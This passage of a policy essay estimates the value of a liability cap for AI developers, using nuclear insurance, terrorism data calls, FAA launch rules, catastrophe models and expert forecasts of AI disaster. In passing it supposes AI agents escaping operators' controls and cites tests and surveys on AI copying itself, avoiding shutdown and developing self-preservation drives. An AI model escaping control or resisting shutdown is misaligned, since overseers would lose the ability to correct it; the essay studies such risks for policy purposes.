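| Method | Saving €6,090 billion over 100 years and insuring it at one-in-a-million odds | About 3,200 times |
| Price of risk | The Swiss premium and the expected loss at odds of 1 in 100,000 | 80 times |

The two errors made Dubin and Rothwell's figure about 7,000 times higher than its inputs implied. The figure went unchallenged for eight years and reached a courtroom, perhaps because few people know roughly what a reactor's liability cap should be worth.

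### Is an unused cap a subsidy?

Some defenders of the Price-Anderson Act deny that it subsidises anyone. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told a Senate subcommittee that the cost of the coverage is part of the price of electricity. Heyes replied in Regulation that this is true of the coverage operators buy, but that the subsidy is in the losses they don't have to cover. Benjamin Zycher had argued in 1992 that there would be a subsidy only if an accident exceeded the limit. Heyes rightly called this "fuzzy thinking", because a driver whose insurance the government pays for is better off whether or not he crashes.

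Geoffrey Rothwell, who had co-written the $22 million estimate, later raised a better objection. His *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (2002) concluded that the act had provided "no direct subsidy", as quoted in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. Without the act, an operator might go bankrupt and leave the public with less than the industry pool now provides.

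Suppose a company with one reactor, $500 million of insurance and $5 billion of other assets causes $100 billion of damage. Victims would collect $5.5 billion without the act and $16.3 billion with it, a gain of $10.8 billion. The company would also gain, because it would pay about $166 million into the pool instead of losing its $5 billion. Other nuclear operators would pay for both gains. But if the company had $50 billion of other assets, victims would collect $50.5 billion without the act, so the cap would cost them $34.2 billion. Rothwell's argument therefore holds only when the operator's assets are small compared with the pool.

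Horst also criticises earlier estimates for ignoring bankruptcy, and adds that an owner would close a plant rather than run it at a loss. A cap therefore cannot be worth more to the owner than the profit it makes possible, so the German figure of €67 per kilowatt-hour cannot be what operators gain from the cap.

Small estimates are hard to reconcile with the industry's claim that it needs the cap. Vice President Dick Cheney said nobody would invest in nuclear plants without it, and an executive at New Brunswick Power called Canada's cap a prerequisite for building its Point Lepreau plant. Heyes inferred from the industry's lobbying that it thinks the subsidy is large. Another possibility is that expected losses are small but lenders and shareholders would demand a high price for the risk of losing everything, as in the Swiss formula. Free-market critics at AIER (2026) would test the claim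 by repealing the act.

### What carries over to AI

Anyone who values an AI cap can check the result by calculating how often disasters would have to happen to produce it. This check would have exposed the mistake in the nuclear estimates. If a $10 billion cap saves a developer with $200 billion at most $190 billion per disaster, an expected saving of $5 billion a year requires a disaster at least once every 38 years on average. Someone who thinks disasters are rarer than that has to justify the $5 billion by adding a charge for risk. At annual odds of 1 in 1,000, the Swiss formula would raise the cap's value from $190 million a year to about $1.7 billion, although the formula wasn't designed for losses that large.

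Operating experience can rule out only the highest estimates of the odds of a nuclear catastrophe. More than 3,000 reactor-years without an American catastrophe are strong evidence against odds of 1 in 140, but they are not enough to distinguish one in a million from one in 100 million. A few AI developers with a few years of operation provide much less evidence. Insurance premiums would not supply what is missing. OpenAI's reported $300 million of coverage ends far below a $10 billion cap, so its price would be little help in estimating losses above the cap.

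The engineering evidence is also harder to reproduce for AI. A reactor has a fixed design and stays in one place, and the amount of radioactive material on site limits the damage. AI developers release new models every few months, people can deliberately misuse them, and one flaw can cause harm in thousands of places at once. Such widespread harm also creates a legal problem, because the nuclear cap applies to each event. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the industry's contribution would apply once for each reactor. Lawmakers writing a cap for AI would have to decide whether a flaw that harms 1,000 hospitals counts as one event or 1,000.

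The defence that victims gain from the Price-Anderson pool applies least well to AI. Five AI developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to match the pool's $15 billion, which the richest could afford. But a $10 billion cap alone would create no pool, and without the cap a developer with $200 billion could pay its victims up to 20 times as much.

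## Can AI losses be estimated from scenarios and risk models?

Insurers regularly price disasters larger than any they have paid for, such as a strong earthquake in a city that has never had one. They use catastrophe models, which make up for the missing history with a long list of imagined events, each with a yearly frequency and a loss. The same method could value a cap on AI liability. Recent work has made the losses easier to estimate, but the frequency of an unprecedented AI disaster is still a matter of judgment.

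### From a list of disasters to a price

Suppose a model contains three disasters for which the developer would be liable. The figures are invented, and the cap is again $10 billion for a developer with $200 billion.

| Chance per year | Liability | Cap saves the developer | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $150 billion | $140 billion | $140 million |
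| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $190 billion | $19 million |

The expected saving is $259 million a year. An exceedance curve, which plots the chance per year that losses pass each amount, gives the same answer and shows which losses the saving comes from. The chance of passing $10 billion is 1.11%, because all three disasters cause losses above that amount. The chance drops to 0.11% at $20 billion, 0.01% at $150 billion and zero at $1 trillion.

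Each dollar of a layer costs money only if the loss gets past that dollar. The expected loss in a layer from a to b is therefore the area under the curve between those limits:

∫ P(L > x) dx, from x = a to x = b.

Between $10 billion and $200 billion, the area consists of three rectangles. The first is $10 billion × 1.11%, or $111 million, the second is $130 billion × 0.11%, or $143 million, and the third is $50 billion × 0.01%, or $5 million. If taxpayers covered losses from $10 billion to $100 billion, their expected cost would be the part of the area between those two amounts, or $199 million.

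The curve will be too low if the modeller overlooks a possible disaster. A modeller who had not thought of the $150 billion disaster would have valued the cap at $119 million a year, and could not have found the omission by checking the arithmetic.

### A cyberattack model that reaches $49 billion

The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) includes an exceedance curve for a disaster that AI could plausibly help cause, although the model is not about AI. In the scenario, terrorists release ransomware that spreads by itself through a flaw in a widely used operating system. Treasury staff simulated the attack 10,000 times on a portfolio of about two million policies, built from 61 insurers' data.

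| Chance per year of a larger loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | None |
| 1 in 50 | None |
| 1 in 100 | $3.29 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $49.21 billion |

The average loss was $238.9 million a year. The curve is never below 0.1% between $10 billion and $49.21 billion, so the area under it in that range, which is the value of that layer, is at least $39 million a year. The first $3.29 billion of losses accounts for at least $33 million of the yearly average, so all losses above that, including the layer, account for at most $206 million.

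The range of $39 million to $206 million is narrow compared with the nuclear estimates, but it assumes the model's frequencies are correct. More simulations would smooth the curve but would not test those frequencies. The closest precedent that the U.S. Treasury cites is WannaCry, a ransomware worm that infected about 300,000 computers in 2017. It caused an estimated $4 billion of economic losses, of which insurers paid about $60 million. A count of past attacks therefore cannot show how often one would cost insurers $49 billion.

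Insured losses are also a poor estimate of what a developer would owe. WannaCry's victims bore more than 98% of the damage themselves, so the harm from a similar attack could far exceed the insured amount. But a court might hold the developer liable for only part of the harm. If the developer were liable for the whole $49.21 billion, the cap would save it about $39 billion, but if its share were 20%, the cap would save it nothing.

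### What the Treasury asks insurers

Terrorism insurers have long lacked a useful record of losses. In an annual exercise known as a data call, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires larger insurers to estimate what it would cost them.

The scenario in the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) begins with terrorists hijacking a cargo jet and blowing it up 70 metres above Ashburn, Virginia. The blast damages every building within 500 metres, including 11 data centres. The same group uses malware to disable a large cloud provider, whose customers regain service in stages over a week. The data call specifies the map coordinates, the damage at each distance and the share of workers killed. Each insurer applies these details to its own policies, then divides its total loss among policyholders, itself, its reinsurers and the government.

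The answers added up to about $14.6 billion of insured losses, of which $12.9 billion came from cyber policies. The government would have paid $4.8 billion at first and recovered 140% of that through surcharges on commercial insurance. These estimates depend heavily on the scenario officials choose, since the previous year's exercise, which imagined an attack on Newark, produced only $1.5 billion of losses.

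Insurers fill in the form by assuming the attack has happened and estimating the loss. This gives the size of the loss but not its probability, and a catastrophe model needs both. The Ashburn attack would have an expected insured loss of $146 million a year if its annual probability were 1 in 100, but only $1.46 million if it were 1 in 10,000. Policy records can't supply that probability, because they show what an insurer has covered and where, but not what terrorists are planning.

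The form also excludes legal liability from the losses insurers are to model. The U.S. Treasury says it is hard to project how people would bring claims over an attack by a third party, and it has asked about liability only once, in 2020. By one estimate, liability made up 12% of losses from the September 11 attacks. Omitting that share might be tolerable for a terrorism programme, but liability is the only loss that affects the value of a developer's cap.

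### Copying the exercise for AI

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose a similar exercise for AI. They point out that war games about AI already exist but rarely end with an estimate of the damage, whereas insurers have the staff to produce one and do so routinely. The government can also compel insurers to take part. An estimated 700 or more took part in the terrorism exercise in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a scenario exercise at the Lloyd's insurance market in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

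The Ashburn scenario covers one town and one week of cloud failures, but an AI disaster might be global or set off further disasters. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this is a serious difficulty, but they argue that a bioweapon or a cyberattack does much the same kind of damage whether or not AI was involved, so insurers could reuse what they already know. This argument is convincing for the size of losses, because insurers can estimate the cost of a week-long cloud outage without knowing who or what caused it. In one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

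They also claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. This is harder to accept, because the form has no place for an insurer to say that it considers the Ashburn attack absurd.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one group should write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of underwriters should give each one a probability and a loss. The groups would repeat the process regularly. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund supported Carpenter's research for the paper.

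The paper starts from a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. If the number of disasters in a year and the size of each loss are independent, the average yearly loss is the average number of disasters times the average loss per disaster. The paper then divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. A forecast from past losses covers only the first group. Writing scenarios moves disasters from the third group to the second, where underwriters can at least discuss them.

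This would fill gaps in the list, but it would not provide evidence about frequency. Underwriters will give a number if they must, but they may not know the odds, which was Heyes's complaint about nuclear insurers. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that the process cannot remove deep ambiguity. It claims only that the estimates would improve on a model built from past events alone, which seems right as long as the underwriters' guesses are not wildly too high.

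### An official threshold for rockets

US rules for commercial space launches use a probability to decide where public money begins. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 440—Financial Responsibility* (2006), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each launch. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. The launch company must insure itself up to that amount, but not beyond $500 million or the most coverage available at a reasonable price, whichever is less. The government covers the next $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, roughly $4 billion today, although PolicyRisk, a policy reference site, notes that Congress would have to appropriate the money.

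The threshold limits the value of the public layer. If losses have at most a 1-in-10-million chance of reaching a public layer that covers up to $4 billion, the layer's expected cost is at most $400 per launch, however losses are distributed above that point. This holds only if the FAA's estimate is right and the company's insurance covers losses up to the full maximum probable loss.

The FAA chose the 1-in-10-million figure to make the maximum probable loss positive, not because a study had found how much risk the public should bear. It explained in 1996 that a threshold of 1 in 1 million would have made that loss zero, so launch companies would have needed no insurance. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), written by a panel drawn largely from the industry, recommends moving to 1 in 1 million, which would reduce the insurance that companies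 have to buy. The panel cites about 1,000 launches since 1986 without an injury to the uninvolved public, but that is far too few launches to distinguish odds of 1 in 1 million from 1 in 10 million.

In 2012, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the FAA's calculation of losses "may not be sound". One problem was the FAA's value of $3 million per casualty, which it had used since the 1980s. A single fixed amount also did not reflect the range of losses that GAO said modern models could produce. The FAA has since adopted catastrophe modelling but kept the $3 million figure. GAO later concluded that this figure was probably too low and might leave the government with more risk than Congress intended.

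Inflation alone would raise $3 million in 1986 to about $9 million today. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee says that casualties account for most of the calculation, so a higher value per casualty would raise the maximum probable loss almost in proportion. A launch that now needs $100 million of insurance might need nearly $300 million, which the committee considers unreasonable and probably unobtainable across the industry. In 2018, GAO told the FAA to consult launch companies and insurers about the cost of an updated figure. No claim from the public has ever exceeded a launch company's insurance, so the government's layer has never been used.

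Congress could copy the rule for AI by setting the cap at the loss a developer has a 1-in-10-million chance of exceeding each year. For a developer with $200 billion, such a cap would save at most $20,000 a year in expected payments. That loss would be hard to estimate. The FAA can simulate a rocket's flight path, possible failures, falling debris and the people underneath, but nobody has a comparable simulation for a general-purpose AI model.

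### The AI loss figures so far

The table lists the Treasury's figures beside two that concern AI directly.

| Event | Loss | Chance per year | Above $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newark attack, 2025 data call | $1.5 billion insured | None given | No |
| Ashburn attack, 2026 data call | $14.6 billion insured | None given | Yes |
| Ransomware worm, Treasury model | $49.2 billion insured | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
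| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion paid | Already happened | No |
| AI catastrophe described by Trout and colleagues | About $100 billion of direct damage | None given | Yes |

Only the worm has both a loss above $10 billion and a probability, and its frequency does not depend on what AI can do. The figure from Trout and colleagues is an illustration of how a disaster could spread through the economy. They suggest that $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and businesses stopped investing, as happened to construction after the September 11 attacks. Courts often refuse to award damages for such indirect, purely economic losses, so a developer might never be liable for most of the trillions.

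Evidence about biological misuse is harder to turn into a loss curve. *Dark Speculation* describes a 2024 RAND study in which teams posing as hostile groups planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model. The model made little difference to how viable their plans were. Such an experiment could help an analyst adjust the odds of an attack, but it doesn't provide the starting odds or the size of the damage. The result is also dated, since current models are far more capable.

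Records of ordinary incidents are growing quickly. CSIS, citing the AI insurance seller Testudo Global, reports that the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Lawsuit counts are an imperfect measure of danger because they rise not only when systems do more harm, but also when more people use AI or lawyers find a promising argument. Trout and colleagues therefore compare incidents with usage, which is closer to what an insurer needs. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

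These records are harder to use because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. According to CSIS, no insurer has yet credibly priced the correlated losses that could result from this concentration.

### Can small incidents predict large ones?

Small incidents can be a good guide to the severity of a large one when it would have the same cause and differ only in scale. If a faulty model update costs 100 hospitals $1 million each, an insurer can make a reasonable estimate of the cost at 5,000 hospitals. An insurer can also learn something about a one-week failure of a cloud service from a one-hour failure, although backup systems might run out on the second day.

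The method fails when a large disaster would have a different cause from ordinary incidents. Suppose a developer's products cause 1,000 incidents a year, with losses that average $1 million and follow an exponential distribution, the simplest choice in *Dark Speculation*. The chance that a given incident exceeds $10 billion is then exp(−10,000), a decimal point followed by more than 4,000 zeros, so the cap would be worthless. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, caused by something that plays no part in the ordinary incidents, the cap becomes worth $190 million a year. Yet ten years of incident records would probably look the same in both cases, as would ten years of share prices.

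Engineers estimate the odds of disasters that have never happened by splitting them into steps, and the Congressional Budget Office relied on an engineering study for its odds of a nuclear accident. An analyst could try the same for AI. Suppose AI agents escape their operators' controls 100 times a year, 1 in 1,000 of those escapes spreads to other companies, and 1 in 100 of those causes a $1 trillion disaster. The yearly chance of disaster is then 100 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

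Better reporting could establish the number of escapes fairly soon. The chance of spreading would take longer to estimate, and the chance of the last step would remain a guess until a disaster happened. If the true figures for the two later steps could each be ten times higher or lower than estimated, the yearly chance of disaster could range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The expected saving from the cap would then be between $1.9 million and $19 billion a year.

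Tests could reduce the uncertainty in some of these steps. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use performance test results in place of claims data, and a developer can run an agent through the same simulated task thousands of times. But they report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace, agents would handle tasks about 500 times longer in three years, and a failure rate measured today might be a poor predictor of how often those agents fail.

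An incident database would be most useful for this purpose if it recorded how far each incident got and what stopped it, as well as what it cost. Escapes that operators stopped by chance would be much more worrying than the same number stopped by a well-tested safeguard, even if none caused a financial loss. CSIS proposes a federal database modelled partly on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others, including on near misses.

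## How does expert disagreement change the size of the subsidy?

Valuing a liability cap requires expert judgment, but experts' estimates of the odds differ by a factor of thousands. The cap's value changes in direct proportion to some of these disagreements and is unaffected by others. The most publicized forecasts are about human extinction, which is the wrong event to use when valuing a cap.

### How often, how bad, and how fast the odds fall

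In the running example, the cap saves the developer $190 billion after a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected saving is proportional to the chance of that disaster. The cap is worth $1.9 million a year if the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, and $1.9 billion a year if it is 1 in 100.

Experts can disagree about how severe a disaster would be and still agree on how much the cap is expected to save the developer. Suppose two experts both see a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a very large disaster, but one expects it to cost $200 billion and the other $20 trillion. Both should put the expected saving at $190 million a year, because bankruptcy would spare the developer everything above $200 billion anyway. The larger disaster might leave victims with another $19.8 trillion in uncompensated losses. It could also affect the cap's fair value, since investors charge more for a risk that would bring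 on a depression. Below $200 billion, severity does change the expected saving.

Experts can also agree about small disasters and disagree about how much rarer large ones are. Suppose they all accept a 1% chance each year that the developer's liability will pass $1 billion, and that the chance of passing x billion dollars is 0.01·x^(−α). Here α is the tail index. Doubling the loss cuts the chance to a quarter if α is 2, to a half if α is 1, and by only 29% if α is 0.5. The cap's value is again the area under the curve between $10 billion and $200 billion:

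0.01 × ∫ x^(−α) dx, from x = 10 to x = 200.

In billions of dollars, this equals 0.01 × ln 20 if α is 1, and 0.01 × (200^(1−α) − 10^(1−α)) / (1 − α) otherwise.

| Tail index (α) | Chance per year of passing $10 billion | Chance per year of passing $200 billion | Value of the cap per year | Part between $10 billion and $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4 million | $0.95 million | $0.9 million |
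| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $30 million | $23 million |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 320 | About 1 in 1,400 | $220 million | $137 million |

The largest estimate of the subsidy is about 230 times the smallest, although everyone agrees about the chance of a $1 billion loss. So even if better records of ordinary incidents showed how often AI causes $1 billion of harm, the size of the subsidy could remain almost unknown.

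Much of this gap comes from extrapolating from $1 billion to $10 billion. If the experts agreed on a 1-in-1,000 chance of losses passing $10 billion, the same three tail indices would give $9.5 million, $30 million and $69 million a year, a gap of about seven times. A direct forecast of losses above the cap would therefore be much more useful than a forecast of AI incidents in general.

The tail also determines how much the developer's assets affect the cap's value. Doubling those assets to $400 billion raises the value by about 3% if α is 2, but by about 53% if α is 0.5.

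### Forecasts of extinction

The best-known forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and is described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Its 169 participants were either specialists in threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

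Comparing such figures with the yearly odds in the running example requires a conversion. A chance P over T years is equivalent to a constant yearly chance of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

A 3% chance over 77 years is about 4 in 10,000 a year, and a 0.38% chance is about 1 in 20,000 a year. Simple division gives nearly the same answers here, but it gives too low an annual figure when the probability is high. For a 70% chance over three years, division gives 23% a year, while the correct figure is 33%.

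A constant rate also hides when forecasters expect the danger to come. The tournament's participants gave separate figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100, which imply yearly odds of extinction that are very different from one period to the next.

| Period | Superforecasters, per year | AI experts, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 | 200 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 36 |
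| 2051 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 5 |

The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of about eight for the century but by a factor of 200 for the years to 2030. A cap that Congress passed for only a few years would fall in the period where they disagreed most. The forecasts are also old, since the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to one of their questions, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median among the 1,321 who answered was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The question had no deadline, so nobody can convert the answers into yearly odds. The audience at the Harvard event in the paper's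 title, a discussion held in 2025 or 2026, gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, but they are an even poorer guide to expert opinion because they had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists individual experts' estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss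 of control "in the very near term", which does not translate into a number.

The figure behind Bessent's remarks about a liability shield came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports the figure correctly, but Pringle gives 10% as Hubinger's maximum. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him accurately but then restates the deadline as 2030. Hubinger's estimate implies a chance of at least 1 in 100 per year, while a 2030 deadline would make it at least 1 in 40. Shendruk mainly objects that such numbers rest on no data. That is a fair objection to treating 10% as a measurement, but it applies equally to an estimate near zero.

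Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years. They considered a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%.

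| Forecast | Chance over the whole period | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Tournament AI experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 2026 panel experts, 10% of people killed by 2100, slow progress | 2% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 2026 panel experts, 10% of people killed by 2100, rapid progress | 10% | 1 in 700 |
| Hubinger, extinction within a decade | More than 10% | More than 1 in 100 |
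| Williams, extinction within three years, no regulation or slowdown | 70% | 1 in 3 |

Multiplying the extinction rates by $190 billion would give the wrong value for the cap, because nobody pays damages after extinction. The results would range from $9 million to $63 billion a year.

An expert who is more worried about extinction may have reason to value the cap less. Suppose two experts agree that an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. One thinks courts would survive every catastrophe and could collect the developer's full $200 billion, so she values the cap at $1.9 billion a year. The other thinks nine in ten catastrophes would leave no one alive to bring a lawsuit, so he values it at $190 million a year.

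### Forecasts of disasters that courts could handle

A useful forecast would give the chance that one developer owes more than $10 billion, $50 billion or $200 billion for a single event. No published forecast does this, but several cover disasters of roughly that size.

The June 2026 panel also forecast whether an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks over the next five years. They defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, which fell to 12%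 if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032. The LessWrong post *probability of ai caused disaster* reports a 32% chance on Manifold, a prediction market, that AI would cause 1 million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030. The last row of the table assumes this forecast covered about five years.

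| Event | Forecasters | Chance over the whole period | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050 | Panel experts | 62% | 3.9% |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050 | Panel superforecasters | 70% | 4.8% |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2050 | Public | 35% | 1.7% |
| Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by late 2030 | Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | 21.5% | 4.7% |
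| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion before 2032 | Metaculus users | 40% | 7.9% |
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion before 2030 | Manifold traders | 32% | About 7% |

The yearly figures differ by less than a factor of five, while the extinction estimates differ by a factor of several thousand. Superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts about extinction in 2022, but slightly more pessimistic about these events. If each event in the first row cost one developer $100 billion, a $10 billion cap would be worth about $3.5 billion a year.

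That figure is far too high, mainly because 50 deaths alone are enough to meet the threshold. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths amount to $500 million, one-twentieth of the cap. A forecaster who expected an AI-related train crash but no disaster above $10 billion could reasonably have answered 100%, yet on that forecast the cap would be worth nothing. The Metaculus threshold has the same problem, since 1,000 deaths come to $10 billion, and the cap saves developers money only above that amount.

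The forecasts also count disasters caused by any AI system, while the running example concerns one developer, which pays only if a court finds it liable. Suppose that one in ten of the panel's events caused $100 billion of damage, that one in four of those involved this developer's model, and that the developer had a 30% chance of losing in court. The cap would then be worth about $26 million a year, less than a hundredth of the $3.5 billion. These fractions are invented, but leaving them out would mean assuming that each is 100%.

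The wording of the Metaculus questions makes it especially awkward to adjust for liability. According to *probability of ai caused disaster*, a disaster counts only if the AI behaved unexpectedly and human negligence, such as poor monitoring, did not cause it. Negligence is the most familiar ground for suing a developer, so the questions leave out many of the cases where a cap would matter most.

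Damage in dollars can also differ from what a court would award. A commenter on the same post asked whether the roughly $1 trillion fall in technology shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention would count as an AI disaster. Two of the questions did not clearly exclude it, although investors could hardly have sued DeepSeek for building a competing product.

Saeri and colleagues had to fit even more kinds of harm onto one scale, including democratic collapse, for which no developer would have to pay damages. They warn that their percentages summarise expert belief, not real-world frequencies, and that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated. Adding up the 18 risks would therefore count some disasters more than once. Their scale also describes "severe" financial losses as $100 million to $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones as above $100 billion, so the whole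 public layer in the running example falls in the gap between the two categories.

Forecasts of cybercrime losses are in dollars, but they add up many separate crimes. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025, and the panel's median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If that $70 billion came from 70,000 frauds of $1 million each, a cap that applies to each event would save a developer nothing.

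### A rough measure of the tail

Two Metaculus questions come closest to showing how forecasters think the odds fall as losses grow. Besides the 40% forecast, users gave an 80% chance of an AI malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. These forecasts imply about 0.26 events a year above the lower threshold and 0.08 above the higher one.

The higher dollar threshold is 200 times the lower one, but forecasters expected events above it to be about a third as common, which implies a tail index of about 0.2. The higher death threshold is only ten times the lower one, and the index is about 0.5. *probability of ai caused disaster* reports a figure from a different date for the larger event, 25% instead of 40%, which would raise the dollar index to about 0.3 and the death index to about 0.7.

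All four numbers imply a heavy tail, but the lowest, an index of 0.2, gives an implausible result if taken literally. With 0.26 events a year above $1 billion, a cap for a developer responsible for all of them would be worth about $19 billion a year. To justify that value, the developer would have to lose its entire $200 billion about once a decade. More likely, forecasters thought of deaths when answering one question and dollars when answering the other, or did not compare their answers. Manifold traders made a plainer mistake of this kind, giving a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Those markets had fewer than 15 traders each.

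### Why debate did not bring experts together

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament did not materially move either the superforecasters or the experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in groups of their own type. The organisers then merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts for another round of debate and forecasting. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and could earn money for persuasive arguments.

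Karger and colleagues think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As this explanation predicts, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The forecasting pattern could arise without this bias, because someone who expected dangerous AI only after 2040 would also give low near-term odds and high long-term ones. That expectation is less able to explain why they overestimated other people's worry.

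Participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the tournament's announcement. One said he waited more than a week for replies, had forgotten his own reasoning by then, and found other people's notes hasty and hard to follow. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. The groups may also have differed from the start because of who took part. Effective altruism is a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

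The tournament's early results don't show whom to believe about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across all the settled questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views on long-term risk. Forecasters who gave low odds of catastrophe because they expected slow progress now have a reason to revise them, but those who thought that even very capable AI would be safe do not.

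A smaller follow-up in 2023 brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 worried about it, and looked for events that would change their minds. One of the most informative was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the most and least worried forecasters agreed to a surprising extent on 45 other short-run indicators, and results that both sides expect cannot show which side is right.

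Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people could switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts also knew least about the ideas behind AI safety. In the full sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown.

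Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining basic concepts. His survey doesn't show that this would change many minds, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Only about a tenth of those he invited responded, and most of the safety researchers who did came from one fellowship. The tournament is better evidence on this point, and explanation had little effect there.

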